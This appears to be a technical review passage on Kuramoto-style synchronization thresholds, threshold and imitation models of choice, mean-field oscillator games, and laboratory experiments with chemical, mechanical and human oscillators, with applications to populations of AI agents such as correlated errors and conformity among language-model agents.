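In Kuramoto's model, every oscillator influences every other equally. Coupling them through a network instead changes the critical coupling, but this change alone usually leaves the onset of synchronization continuous. In *Explosive Synchronization Transitions in Scale-free Networks*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Gómez and colleagues (2011) found that the onset becomes abrupt in a scale-free network if each oscillator's natural frequency equals its number of contacts. They simulated 1,000 oscillators with an average of six contacts each. In random networks, where most oscillators have similar numbers of contacts, r rose gradually as coupling increased. In a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many contacts, r stayed near 0 and then jumped to nearly 1, with strong hysteresis. The jump disappeared when they kept the same network and frequencies but assigned the frequencies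 to oscillators at random.

A star-shaped network shows why the synchronized state collapses all at once. The hub has n contacts and natural frequency n, and each of the n outer units has one contact and natural frequency 1. While synchronized, they all run at the average frequency, 2n/(n + 1), so each outer unit must speed up by (n − 1)/(n + 1). Its single link can speed it up by at most the coupling strength. If the coupling falls below (n − 1)/(n + 1), all the outer units fall out of step with the hub at the same time. For n = 10, this happens at a coupling of 0.82, and r is still 0.91 just before.

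In the large scale-free network, units kept their own frequencies almost until they locked, so there was no partial order beforehand to serve as a warning. Jumps also occur under somewhat looser assumptions. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues still saw them when a share of the units had frequencies unrelated to their number of contacts, though not when the share was too large. *Explosive synchronization with partial degree-frequency correlation* (2014) describes how added randomness in the frequencies can produce a jump even in some networks without hubs. *Explosive synchronization transitions in complex neural network* (2012) reports hysteresis in scale-free networks of model neurons, which are not pure phase oscillators. Software could also have a link between contacts and natural frequency, since a program that receives more messages may well act more often.

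### Contrarians

Some units may avoid what the others do. *Conformists and contrarians in a Kuramoto model with identical natural frequencies* (Hong and Strogatz, 2011) divides a population into conformists, which are attracted to the average phase, and contrarians, which are repelled by it. All the units have the same natural frequency, so differences in frequency cannot explain a lack of full order.

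In the simplest ordered state, the conformists share one phase and the contrarians share the opposite phase. If contrarians make up a share p of the population, r is 1 − 2p, so with 20% contrarians r is only 0.6, even though every unit is locked to the common rhythm. Hong and Strogatz found four types of equilibrium and many more complicated states.

In a population with different natural frequencies, contrarians also raise the threshold. If they respond as strongly as conformists do, a small amount of order attracts a share 1 − p of the units and pushes away a share p, so the critical coupling becomes K_c/(1 − 2p). With 20% contrarians it is 1.67 times as high, and with half or more, a small amount of order never grows. If the 20% instead repel others but follow the average themselves, the threshold rises by the same factor, but above it these units synchronize with the rest and r can approach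 1. Measuring how strongly units influence one another on average would not distinguish these two populations.

### When differences help

In Kuramoto's model, more diversity always raises the threshold when there is a single Lorentzian peak, but not always when there are two. Moving the two peaks from d = γ to d = 10γ makes the population far more diverse but leaves the first threshold at 4γ. This weakens the case that variety protects a population from lockstep.

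In other systems, differences among the oscillators help them synchronize rather than hinder them. *Symmetric States Requiring System Asymmetry* (2016), by Takashi Nishikawa and Adilson Motter, presents networks in which the fully synchronized state is stable only if the oscillators differ. In *Random heterogeneity outperforms design in network synchronization* (2021), Zhang, Ocampo-Espindola and colleagues studied oscillators that respond to one another after a delay. Delays can make the synchronized state of identical units unstable, and random differences among the units consistently restored synchronization. At intermediate levels of difference, random mismatches worked better than settings designed to help the units synchronize. Experiments on a network of electrochemical oscillators supported the finding.

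These results show that when responses are delayed, we cannot infer from Kuramoto's formula whether diversity helps or hinders synchronization, though they do not show that it usually helps. Messages between software agents take time to arrive and to process, so the effect of diversity in agent populations needs to be tested directly.

### Small populations

A finite population has no exact threshold. Pazó shows that when natural frequencies are spread uniformly and N is finite, the jump is replaced by a series of splits that break up the locked population as K falls. These splits crowd together at K_c only as N grows. If the frequencies are spaced evenly from −γ to γ with a unit at each end, the first split lies above K_c by roughly one part in N, or 1% for 100 units. Drawing the frequencies at random adds the much larger error in g(0).

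Chance can also hide hysteresis in a small population. In the example with group interactions, an r of 0.26 was enough to tip the population into order. Sixteen uncoupled units exceed that level by chance about a third of the time, so a population of 16 would probably switch states soon after entering the range between the two thresholds, whether the experimenter was raising or lowering K. Among 1,000 units, a chance fluctuation that large is practically impossible.

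The table shows how each change affects the threshold. Formulas with γ assume Lorentzian peaks unless the row lists another spread, and they leave out noise.

| Changed assumption | Does a threshold exist? | How order appears | Where the threshold lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: one rounded peak, sine interaction | Yes | Continuously, as a square root | 2/(πg(0)) |
| Uniform spread | Yes | Jump to 0.79, no hysteresis | 4γ/π |
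| Two peaks, d between 0.58γ and γ | Yes, one for entering and one for leaving | Jump with hysteresis | Entering: 2/(πg(0)); leaving: lower |
| Two peaks far apart | Yes | Two groups, which later merge | 4γ; merger near 2d |
| Second harmonic weaker than the first | Yes | In proportion to the excess coupling | Unchanged |
| Response lags by an angle α | Only if α is below a quarter of a cycle | Continuously | 2γ/cos α |
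| Strong group interactions | Yes, one for entering and one for leaving | Jump with hysteresis | Entering: unchanged; leaving: lower, possibly negative |
| Frequency equal to number of contacts, network with hubs | Yes, one for entering and one for leaving | Jump with hysteresis | Depends on the network |
| Share p of equally responsive contrarians | Only if p is below one half | Order stays incomplete | K_c/(1 − 2p) |
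| Delayed responses | Depends on the delay | Varies | Diversity can help or hinder order |
| Finite population | Only approximately | Blurred; jumps and hysteresis may be hidden | Shifts with N and with the sample of units |

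## Theory for agents that choose: shared signals, imitation and incentives

The models so far describe units that cycle, but most AI agents choose an action and then wait for the next input, so the theory must also cover choices.

### Alignment without mutual influence

A shared signal can align oscillators that do not affect one another, whether the signal is rhythmic, like a blinking LED, or random. Jun-nosuke Teramae and Dan Tanaka showed in *Robustness of the Noise-Induced Phase Synchronization in a General Class of Limit Cycle Oscillators* (2004) that weak common noise brings many kinds of identical, uncoupled oscillators into phase. A simple example of such noise is a series of small kicks at random times, each of which shifts a unit at phase θ by ε sin θ. Two units that are almost in phase receive slightly different shifts, so each kick multiplies the small gap between them by 1 +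 ε cos θ. Because the kicks come at random times, they widen the gap as often as they narrow it, and by similar percentages. These percentage changes compound, so the gap shrinks overall. For example, a gap that grows by 20% and then shrinks by 20% ends up 4% smaller.

On average, each kick lowers the logarithm of the gap by about ε²/4. With ε = 0.2, the gap falls to a tenth of its size after about 230 kicks. Kicks half as strong take about four times as many repetitions but still shrink the gap, so there is no threshold signal strength.

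Common noise cannot remove differences in natural frequency, because it has no frequency for the units to match. Two units with slightly different frequencies stay close in phase for long stretches, and then one slips a full cycle ahead. The outcome also depends on how a unit's response varies with its phase. If a kick shifts a unit at phase θ by ε sin 2θ, units half a cycle apart always shift equally, so the population can settle into two opposed groups.

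A single unit can demonstrate this mechanism. If it receives the same sequence of kicks twice, starting from a different phase each time, its two responses will converge as those of two separate units would.

### Why more agents do not average out a common error

Many actions are quantities rather than phases, such as the size of an order or a forecast. A large population's average is more reliable when individual errors cancel, and how far they cancel depends on the correlation between them.

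Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains N terms of σ² from the agents themselves and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ² from ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as the population grows, but the second does not depend on N. With 100 agents and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.005σ² + 0.5σ², or 0.505σ². If the 100 agents were independent, it would be 0.01σ². With a million agents and the same correlation, it would still be about 0.5σ².

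The formula also gives the number of independent agents that would do equally well. For 100 agents with ρ = 0.5, that number is about two. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the population. Even with a correlation of 0.01, which few experiments could detect, 100 agents do only as well as about 50 independent ones.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply this formula to language models that trade in a simulated market. They measured a correlation close to 0.5 among seven models. They split each order into two parts. If a share costs $100 and a trader's information implies a value of $120, one part of the order responds to the $20 gap and moves the price towards that value. The formula applies to the other part, which may come from a recent trend or the wording of a news item.

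Having everyone respond to the gap together is useful if their information is right. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, a larger share of language-model traders kept the price closer to the true value when their information was accurate, and pushed it further away when they all read the same false commentary.

The same correlation ρ between errors can come from a shared source of error or from agents copying one another. For example, if each error is the sum of a part common to all agents and a private part of equal variance, ρ is 0.5 without any contact between them. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter can give the agents exactly the same input many times. Agents that respond only to the input then vary independently, and their correlation across repetitions is zero. Any remaining correlation must come from mutual influence or from something else the agents share, such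 as the same random draws.

### Thresholds for acting

Other decisions are yes or no, such as whether to sell or hold. The simplest model gives every agent a threshold and lets it act when a signal exceeds that threshold, like the concertgoers who each opened an umbrella at a personal level of rain. In a large population, the share that acts at signal s is then the share of thresholds below s. Participation rises with the signal at a rate g(s), the density of thresholds at that level. (In Kuramoto's model, g stood for the density of natural frequencies.)

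If the agents' thresholds follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, participation rises from 10% to 90% as the signal rises by about 2.6σ. Participation therefore rises more steeply when the agents' thresholds are more similar. If all thresholds are equal, all the agents act at the same instant.

In such a response, participation returns along the same curve when the signal falls, and there is no collective instability. Copies of one program with a hard-coded limit could behave this way.

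### Adding imitation

Now let agents also respond to how many others are acting. Write a for the share that acts, and suppose that an agent acts if

$$s + J\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

exceeds its threshold. J is the strength of imitation, in the same units as the signal. A change from nobody acting to everybody acting has the same effect on an agent as a rise of J in the signal.

Suppose a slightly stronger signal leads an extra 1% of the population to act. Their example adds J/100 to the total influence on everyone else, which leads another Jg% to act. Those agents lead another (Jg)²% to act, and so on. If Jg is below 1, the additions shrink and the total comes to 1/(1 − Jg) times the original 1%. If Jg is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and participation keeps climbing until the total influence reaches a range where few agents have their thresholds.

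Let s = 0 be the centre of the distribution of thresholds, where half the agents would act without imitation. The response to a changing signal then contains a jump if

$$J\,g(0) > 1$$

For Gaussian thresholds, g(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the condition is J > 2.5σ. Like Kuramoto's critical coupling, this limit depends on the density at the centre of the distribution.

When J = 2 and σ = 1, J g(0) is 0.80. Imitation makes the response at the centre about five times as steep, but there is no jump. With J still at 2 and σ = 0.5, J g(0) is 1.60, and at s = 0 participation can settle at either 3% or 97%.

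| Signal s | No imitation, σ = 0.5 | J = 2, σ = 1 | J = 2, σ = 0.5, rising signal | J = 2, σ = 0.5, falling signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 34% | 23% | 1% | 1% |
| −0.1 | 42% | 33% | 2% | 94% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 67% | 6% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 77% | 99% | 99% |

As the signal rises, participation climbs slowly to 17% and then jumps to 99% at s = 0.18. Without imitation, 64% of the agents would have acted at that signal. Imitation therefore holds agents back at first and then brings nearly all of them in at once. A population that seems unusually inactive as the signal grows may be close to such a jump. There is also hysteresis, since participation jumps back down only when the signal has fallen to s = −0.18.

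The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced this approach in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

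The two crowds are almost identical, so a survey of their average attitudes would not tell them apart. Granovetter's crowd is so sensitive because it is exactly at the critical point, where each person who joins leads one more to join. In small populations near that point, the coupling and the diversity are not enough to predict the outcome.

Economists and physicists study closely related models. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001), William Brock and Steven Durlauf analyse people who choose between two options, gain from agreeing with the average choice and correctly anticipate that average. If the gain from agreement is large enough, several outcomes are possible. In the random-field Ising model of a magnet, atoms tend to point the same way, but a random local field pushes each one in its own direction. These local fields correspond to the agents' thresholds, and the model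 has the same jumps and hysteresis.

### Noisy choices and the wrong majority

A language model may choose differently when it receives the same prompt twice, so a fixed threshold describes it poorly. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, use a noisy version of the model. They show one agent at a time the current opinions of all the others and ask which of two options it supports. The agents have no memory, and nothing in the prompt tells them to conform. Let m be the majority's margin, the share supporting option A minus the share supporting B. The probability that the agent picks A is then close to

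$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force β is the steepness with which a choice follows the majority, and the bias h is the agent's own leaning towards A. (A later section reports the values measured for nine language models.)

In a steady state, the agents' new choices must reproduce the margin they responded to. The margin of new choices is 2P − 1, so

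$$m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

If the agents have no bias, an even split (m = 0) always satisfies the equation. A small margin m leads to new choices with a margin of about βm, so it shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. Just above this threshold, the steady margin rises from zero in proportion to √(β − 1), and chance determines which option gets the majority. The majority has about 75% of the population at β = 1.1 and 98% at β = 2.

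This is the threshold model, except that each agent draws a new threshold every time it chooses. The majority force β corresponds to J g(0). Independent randomness in the choices therefore acts like diversity, much as noise did for Kuramoto's oscillators.

With a bias towards A, one might expect the population always to end up at A. But if β is above 1 and the bias is small, a population that starts with a large majority for B can stay there. To find the largest bias for which this is possible, plot both sides of the equation against m. A stable majority for B is a point at negative m where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. As h increases, the curve moves up until it only just touches the diagonal, and beyond that there is no such point. Where the two touch, their slopes are equal, which means

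$$\beta(1-m^2)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=-\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

Inserting this value of m into the steady-state equation gives the limit of the bias:

$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 the limit is 0.27.

| Majority force β | Largest bias h_c | Chance of picking A in an evenly split group, at that bias | Share still supporting B, at that bias |
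|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 51% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% | 95% |

Strong conformity can thus keep a population at an option that its members would almost never choose in an evenly split group. Testing agents one at a time would miss this. It might also measure h incorrectly, because h describes an agent that sees an evenly split group, not one that sees nobody.

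The outcome also depends on where the population starts. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the population stays with B if more than about 72% of agents support B at the start, and otherwise moves to A. In a finite population, chance will eventually push the share supporting B across this threshold, but the expected wait grows roughly exponentially with the number of agents.

De Marzo and colleagues extend the equation to include stubborn agents that never change their opinion. For the same β and h, the extended equation predicts that it takes about 40 stubborn supporters of B to switch 100 ordinary agents from A to B. If the stubborn agents then leave, the others stay with B. Only about four stubborn supporters of A are then needed to bring them back, because the bias also favors A.

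### Would rational agents synchronize?

The models so far have assumed how agents respond to one another, but an agent that plans ahead might respond quite differently from an oscillator. To study whether self-interested agents would synchronize at all, Yin, Mehta and colleagues (2012), in *Synchronization of coupled oscillators is a game*, turned Kuramoto's model into a game. Each oscillator speeds up or slows down to minimize its own long-run average cost, which includes the effort of changing speed and a penalty for being out of phase with the others. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no oscillator can reduce its cost by changing only its own behaviour.

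Disorder is always an equilibrium of this game. If the others are spread evenly around the circle, every phase is equally far from them on average, so an oscillator gains nothing from effort. A synchronized equilibrium appears only if effort is cheap enough. Let R be the price of effort, D the strength of independent noise, and γ the half-width of a uniform spread of natural frequencies. In this notation, Mehta and Meyn give the critical price as

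$$R_c=\frac{1}{8D\gamma}\arctan\frac{\gamma}{D}$$

which approaches 1/(8D²) for identical oscillators. With D = 0.05, the critical price is 50 if the oscillators are identical and 17 if γ is 0.2. Diversity therefore works against synchronization here too, since the more varied population synchronizes only if effort costs about a third as much. The arctangent also appears in the critical coupling of the ordinary Kuramoto model with noise and the same spread of frequencies. In numerical solutions, the best response resembles Kuramoto's sine, so his equation is a fair approximation to how a self-interested oscillator would behave.

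Carmona, Cormier and Soner (2022), in *Synchronization in a Kuramoto Mean Field Game*, proved that such a threshold exists for a very large population of identical agents. In their version, an agent incurs a penalty of ½u² for changing its speed by u, and a penalty of κ(1 − r cos θ) for being at an angle θ from the average phase, where κ sets how heavily being out of step is penalized. Agents also discount future penalties at a rate δ, which is lower for more patient agents.

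A short argument gives the threshold. While r is small, an agent saves κr sin θ per unit of time for each unit of phase by which it moves closer to the average. The saving lasts until noise has scrambled the agent's phase, which happens at the rate D, or until it lies too far in the future to matter, which happens at the rate δ. In total the move is worth κr sin θ/(δ + D), and because effort costs ½u², the best u equals this amount. The agent therefore behaves like a Kuramoto oscillator with coupling K = κ/(δ + D). Identical oscillators with noise synchronize if K exceeds 2D, so the critical price is

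$$\kappa_c=2D(\delta+D)$$

Carmona and colleagues establish this threshold rigorously. For D = 0.5, it is 0.5 if agents do not discount, 1 if δ = 0.5, and 10.5 if δ = 10. Patient agents synchronize more easily because they give more weight to the later benefits of synchronizing. In a numerical example with a threshold of 1, the population dispersed at κ = 0.8. At κ = 2, a population that started in two clusters quickly merged into one.

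Munoz (2026) points out in *Uniqueness of synchronized stationary equilibria in the Kuramoto mean field game* that, as agents become extremely short-sighted, only the ratio κ/δ matters and the game turns into the ordinary Kuramoto model with noise. The standard model therefore describes agents that respond to the current state of the population and do not plan.

Munoz also showed that order in this game grows continuously from zero as κ rises above the threshold. If the average pulls on agents with an assumed strength and every agent responds optimally, the agents together produce a pull, which must equal the assumed one in equilibrium. Munoz proved that the curve of produced against assumed pull is strictly concave, so it flattens steadily from its initial slope of κ/κ_c. Above the threshold, the curve therefore starts steeper than the diagonal and crosses it exactly once more. This crossing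 gives the only synchronized equilibrium, apart from the choice of the common phase, and its order becomes complete only as κ tends to infinity. Below the threshold, *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods* (2026) shows that every equilibrium ends in disorder, whatever state the population starts in.

These results are for identical agents. *Kuramoto Mean Field Game with Intrinsic Frequencies* (Carmona, Cormier and Soner, 2025) adds differences in natural frequency. In one example, a Gaussian spread with a standard deviation of 1 raises the threshold from 12 to 13.77. In another, half the agents have a frequency of 2 and half a frequency of −2. The formula for when disorder becomes unstable then gives a threshold of 11.18, but synchronized equilibria already exist at κ = 9. Two-peaked spreads cause a similar difficulty in Kuramoto's own model.

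### Two options and self-fulfilling expectations

Höfer and Soner (2024), in *Synchronization Games*, replace the circle with two states, which brings the game closer to a yes-or-no choice. Agents switch between the states at random at a rate ν and can pay to switch faster. An agent in either state pays κ times the share of the population in the other. The threshold has the same form as before:

$$\kappa_c=2\nu(\delta+2\nu)$$

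Below κ_c, an even split is the only steady equilibrium. Above κ_c there are two more, each with a majority in a different state. The formula implies that the majority's margin at first grows in proportion to κ − κ_c rather than to its square root.

If κ lies between κ_c and κ_c + δ²/4, the initial majority always wins, but this range is narrow, running from 6 to 6.25 when ν = δ = 1. At higher κ, a population that starts near an even split has many possible equilibrium paths, some of which circle the even split before settling on one side. The path depends on what agents expect the others to do, and more than one expectation can prove correct, so κ, the noise and the initial split do not determine which option wins. If agents do not discount the future, the majority swings back and forth forever in some equilibria.

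All these games assume that agents correctly anticipate the population's future, which is a strong assumption for real agents. Mehta and Meyn ran a simulation with a weaker assumption, in which one of 200 oscillators learns how strongly, and with what phase offset, to respond to the others, which follow Kuramoto's rule. Its learning speed is proportional to r², so it learns quickly if the others are synchronized and slowly if they are not. Existing synchronization may therefore help newcomers learn to synchronize.

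### When an equilibrium harms its members

In *On the Efficiency of Equilibria in Mean-field Oscillator Games*, Yin, Mehta and colleagues compare equilibria with the solution of a related welfare problem. You can make such a comparison by hand for the two-state game. With ν = 1 and agents that do not discount the future, κ_c is 4. At κ = 8, the synchronized equilibrium has 68% of the agents in one state. Every agent is better off than in an even split, with an average cost of 3.68 per unit of time instead of 4.

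These agents synchronize too little. An agent that joins the majority reduces its own cost of being out of step and also the cost of the agents it joins, but it ignores the second benefit. Minimizing the average cost would require counting both, which has the same effect as doubling κ. For κ between 2 and 4, the agents would therefore have a slightly lower average cost with a majority, but none of them has enough incentive to help form one.

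The conclusion changes if acting together is itself harmful. Suppose every agent also loses C times the square of the majority's margin, perhaps because they all use the same server. One agent among very many cannot change the margin, so it treats this loss as fixed and behaves exactly as before. The threshold is therefore still 4, whether synchronization helps or harms the agents. At κ = 8 the majority is still 68%, but if C is above about 2.4, every agent is worse off than in an even split.

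Electric water heaters can help balance supply and demand on the grid because each can heat its water earlier or later without anyone noticing. Mehta and Meyn warn that badly designed control could synchronize the heaters and cause massive surges in power consumption.

Agents can also harm themselves by settling on the wrong option, even if agreeing does no harm in itself. In the noisy-choice model with β = 2 and h = 0.2, about 94% of a population can remain with B although every agent leans towards A. If that leaning reflects a real advantage, they would all gain by switching to A together, but an agent that sees a majority for B will usually choose B. In other cases the agents gain and outsiders lose, for example if pricing programs settle on a high price that their customers pay.

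## Laboratory experiments with chemical, mechanical and human oscillators

To test Kuramoto's threshold, an experimenter needs to vary the coupling and diversity of a population of oscillators independently. Electrochemists can do this with arrays of metal wires that dissolve in acid.

### Dissolving wires

A nickel wire in sulfuric acid at a suitable constant voltage dissolves at a rate that rises and falls periodically, and the current through the wire tracks this rate. Each wire has its own resistor, and small adjustments to that resistor change the wire's natural frequency. Zhang and colleagues, who used these wires to study random differences, note that the wires behave slightly differently even when all the resistors have the same nominal value.

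To couple the wires, experimenters add one more resistor, which carries the current of the whole array. When one wire draws more current, the voltage lost in the shared resistor rises, and every other wire receives slightly less. The wires therefore influence one another through a shared state. For an array of N wires, *Partial synchronization of relaxation oscillators with repulsive coupling in autocatalytic integrate-and-fire model* (2018) gives the coupling strength as

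$$K=\frac{N R_s}{R_p}$$

where R_s is the shared resistance and R_p the resistance belonging to each wire. The average voltage at a wire depends only on the sum R_s + R_p/N. With 64 wires, individual resistors of 640 ohms and no shared resistor give K = 0. Individual resistors of 576 ohms and a shared one of 1 ohm give K = 0.11, and the sum is 10 ohms in both cases. Experimenters can thus change the coupling while the other conditions stay constant, an advantage that *Complexity of globally coupled chaotic electrochemical oscillators* (2000) also points out.

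István Kiss, Yumei Zhai and John Hudson used such an array for the best-known test of the theory, *Emerging Coherence in a Population of Chemical Oscillators* (2002). They measured the natural frequencies of 64 uncoupled nickel wires, then recorded the order r at different coupling strengths. Order appeared at a critical coupling and grew continuously above it, as Kuramoto had predicted more than 25 years earlier. The start of this rise is hard to see because, with 64 wires, chance alone produces an r of about 0.11. The researchers also studied the effect of population size and found that the theory applies, with some modifications, even to wires whose currents vary chaotically.

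K in this experiment is a ratio of resistances, whereas Kuramoto's K is a frequency. To convert one into the other, we need to know how much a small change in voltage shifts a wire's timing. If an experimenter infers this factor from the observed onset, the data can't test the predicted onset, only how order grows beyond it. Measuring the phase response of a single wire gives the factor independently.

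The shape of a unit's cycle also affects synchronization. Near the voltage at which oscillation begins, the current varies smoothly. At higher voltages the wires become relaxation oscillators, which build up slowly and then discharge in a spike. In the 2018 experiment, the wires tended to push one another apart in phase, yet r increased as the team raised the voltage. Even knowing K and every unit's natural frequency may therefore not be enough to predict how much order appears.

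### Beads coupled by light or through a solution

The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction repeatedly switches a catalyst between two states with different colours. If the catalyst sits on small beads, each bead can oscillate by itself. Taylor, Tinsley and Showalter describe coupling the beads either by having a computer adjust the light that falls on each one or by letting them exchange chemicals with the surrounding solution.

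*First-order synchronization transition in a large population of strongly coupled relaxation oscillators* (2018) uses light. A camera monitored 2,600 beads, and the team first measured each bead's natural frequency under uniform illumination so that they could pick beads with the spread of frequencies they wanted. In each experiment they raised K and then lowered it again. With 1,000 beads, all coupled to one another, r followed different paths as K rose and as it fell, which is hysteresis. Kuramoto's model predicts no hysteresis for the distribution of frequencies they used, which had a single peak and a standard deviation of 0.012 radians per second. But the model assumes weak coupling, and these beads are relaxation oscillators that were strongly coupled. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the paths, because it would give 1,000 beads an r of only about 0.03.

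Toth, Taylor and Tinsley (2006), in *Collective Behavior of a Population of Chemically Coupled Oscillators*, coupled about 10,000 beads through the solution around them. In 2009 Annette Taylor, Mark Tinsley, Kenneth Showalter and two colleagues extended this work to about 100,000 beads in a stirred solution. They varied the density of beads and the rate at which beads and solution exchanged chemicals, and observed two kinds of transition (*Modeling biological synchronization*, Physics Today, 2009). In one, beads oscillated out of step at low density and gradually synchronized as the density rose. In the other, no bead oscillated at low density, and above a threshold density they all suddenly began to oscillate together.

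Physics Today's *A nonbiological system offers insight into biological synchronization* explains the sudden transition. A bead turns from red to blue when it accumulates enough bromous acid, HBrO₂, which speeds up its own production. At low density, the acid escapes into the solution, where bromide removes it, so the bead stays red. At higher density, the beads release acid faster than bromide can remove it. Acid then builds up in the solution, so less escapes from each bead and the whole population switches on. Biologists call this dependence on density "quorum sensing", after bacteria that change their behaviour once enough of them are present.

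A sensor that measures only the solution cannot easily distinguish these two transitions, because unsynchronized beads cancel one another in the average and beads that are not oscillating contribute nothing to it. Distinguishing them requires observing individual beads, which the team filmed with high-speed video. If single beads below the threshold change colour at different times, they are already oscillating but are not synchronized. If they all stay red, there are no phases to align and r has no meaning. The sudden transition therefore resembles models of agents that act once enough others do more than it resembles Kuramoto's model, in which every unit is always cycling.

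### Metronomes on a shared support

Mechanical oscillators can also affect one another through their support. In *Synchronization of metronomes*, Pantaleone (2002) put two small metronomes on a light wooden board that rested on two empty soda cans. When a pendulum swings to the left, the board moves slightly to the right and shifts the timing of the other pendulum. At 208 ticks a minute, the metronomes synchronized within tens of seconds.

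Pantaleone determined diversity and coupling separately. He found the difference in natural frequency by taking the metronomes off the board and timing how long their ticks took to coincide again. He calculated the coupling from the masses and dimensions of the parts, and the result agreed reasonably well with the measured motion of the board. On the board, the faster metronome ticked slightly ahead, and its lead grew with the difference in natural frequency. Above a certain difference the two no longer locked, as in the clapping example. A simulation matched these leads, though Pantaleone had chosen one of its parameters to fit the data.

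Adding 2 kg to the board reduced the coupling about tenfold, but the metronomes still synchronized. Wetting the surface under the cans damped the board's motion, and the pendulums settled half a cycle apart. The properties of a shared support can therefore change both the strength of the coupling and the pattern that appears.

For a given board and set of metronomes, the coupling grows with the square of the beat frequency. This fits the finding in *The rhythm of coupled metronomes* (2013) that metronomes on a rotating platform swing in phase when their frequency exceeds a critical value. Synchronization also weakened as metronomes were added to the platform. In Pantaleone's set-up, by contrast, each added metronome also adds weight, so the board moves about as much with seven as with two. Pantaleone showed that systems of many metronomes approximately obey Kuramoto's equation. In *Kuramoto-type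 phase transition with metronomes* (2013), Boda, Ujvári and colleagues used a rotating platform to demonstrate the synchronization threshold in the classroom.

When metronomes are divided between two connected supports, only some of them may synchronize. Martens, Thutupalli and colleagues (2013), in *Chimera States in Mechanical Oscillator Networks*, put 15 metronomes on each of two swings and joined the swings with adjustable springs. With strong coupling, all 30 metronomes moved together. With weak coupling, the metronomes on each swing synchronized with one another but moved opposite to those on the other swing. At intermediate coupling, one group synchronized while the phases of the other spread over the whole cycle, which theorists call a chimera state. This state lasted as long as the experiments did, typically up to 1,500 cycles.

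The synchronized group could form on either swing, depending on how the team started the experiment, and simulations with identical metronomes produced the same states, so differences between the metronomes do not explain the split. For some settings, the starting state also determined whether a chimera appeared. The team measured order separately on each swing, which avoids the problem that r for the whole population is near 0 when two groups oscillate in opposite phase.

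Chimera states can occur in small groups. Ebrahimzadeh, Schiek and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Chimera States in Phase-Lag Coupled Mechanical Oscillators*, produced one with three metronomes and computer-controlled coupling. Two synchronized, while the third ran at a different average frequency. Even almost identical units may not all synchronize. *Spatially Organized Dynamical States in Chemical Oscillator Networks* studies chimeras in a ring of 20 electrodes whose natural frequencies the team had tuned to within a thousandth of a cycle per second.

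### Applause

People can change their own natural frequency, which may explain why rhythmic applause starts and stops. Néda, Ravasz and colleagues recorded audiences after theatre and opera performances in Romania and Hungary (*Physics of the rhythmic applause*, 2000). Fast, disordered clapping suddenly became rhythmic, and individual clappers slowed to about half their earlier rate. The average noise fell because there were fewer claps. These changes were consistent across 47 recordings.

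The team also asked 73 high-school students to clap alone, first as they would right after a good performance and then as they would during rhythmic applause. In the second case they clapped about half as fast on average, and the spread of their rates was about 2.5 times smaller. Since the critical coupling is proportional to this spread, slowing down could bring a crowd past the threshold without an increase in K.

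A simulation of 70 Kuramoto oscillators shows the effect. Their natural frequencies had a standard deviation of 0.91 radians per second, which puts the critical coupling at 1.45, and K was 0.8. After 21 seconds the team doubled every oscillator's natural period. This halved the spread and lowered the threshold to 0.73, and a common rhythm gradually appeared. It faded when the oscillators sped up again. (The formula for the critical coupling printed in the paper is too small by a factor of 2π; the thresholds here come from the standard formula, which agrees with the simulation.)

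Néda and colleagues suggest that real audiences lose the rhythm because they clap faster to make more noise, which widens the spread in their clapping rates again. *The sound of many hands clapping*, a shorter account of the research, describes how the interval between claps gradually shortens as the rhythm disappears.

The team chose K = 0.8 for the simulation, but nobody measured the coupling in the concert halls. The argument also depends on K staying the same when people slow down. If every clap a person hears shifts their timing by a fixed fraction of a cycle, then K halves when everyone claps half as often. Synchronization then depends on the spread of clapping rates relative to the average rate, which was only about 1.3 times smaller during slow clapping. The recordings also don't show whether people slow down before a rhythm forms or because they hear one forming. The review *Statistical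 physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes a later model in which clappers switch between a fast and a slow mode and aim only for a certain noise level, whether or not they synchronize.

### Violinists who can ignore one another

Shahal, Wurzberg and colleagues (2020), in *Synchronization of complex human networks*, had much better control over who influenced whom. Sixteen professional violinists played electric violins without seeing one another, and heard only what a computer-controlled mixing system sent to their noise-cancelling headphones. They repeated a phrase of about four seconds and tried to synchronize with what they heard. The coupling strength was the volume of another violin relative to the player's own.

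Without coupling, the players' tempos drifted apart. The team then lowered the coupling from 0.5 to 0 over four minutes. Order persisted down to weaker coupling when all the players heard one another than when they heard only their neighbours in a line. Order did not fall to zero in the time available, which the team had limited to keep the players focused. These runs give no precise threshold, because order can persist for a while after the coupling has become too weak to sustain it. They also cannot reveal hysteresis, because the team did not raise the coupling again.

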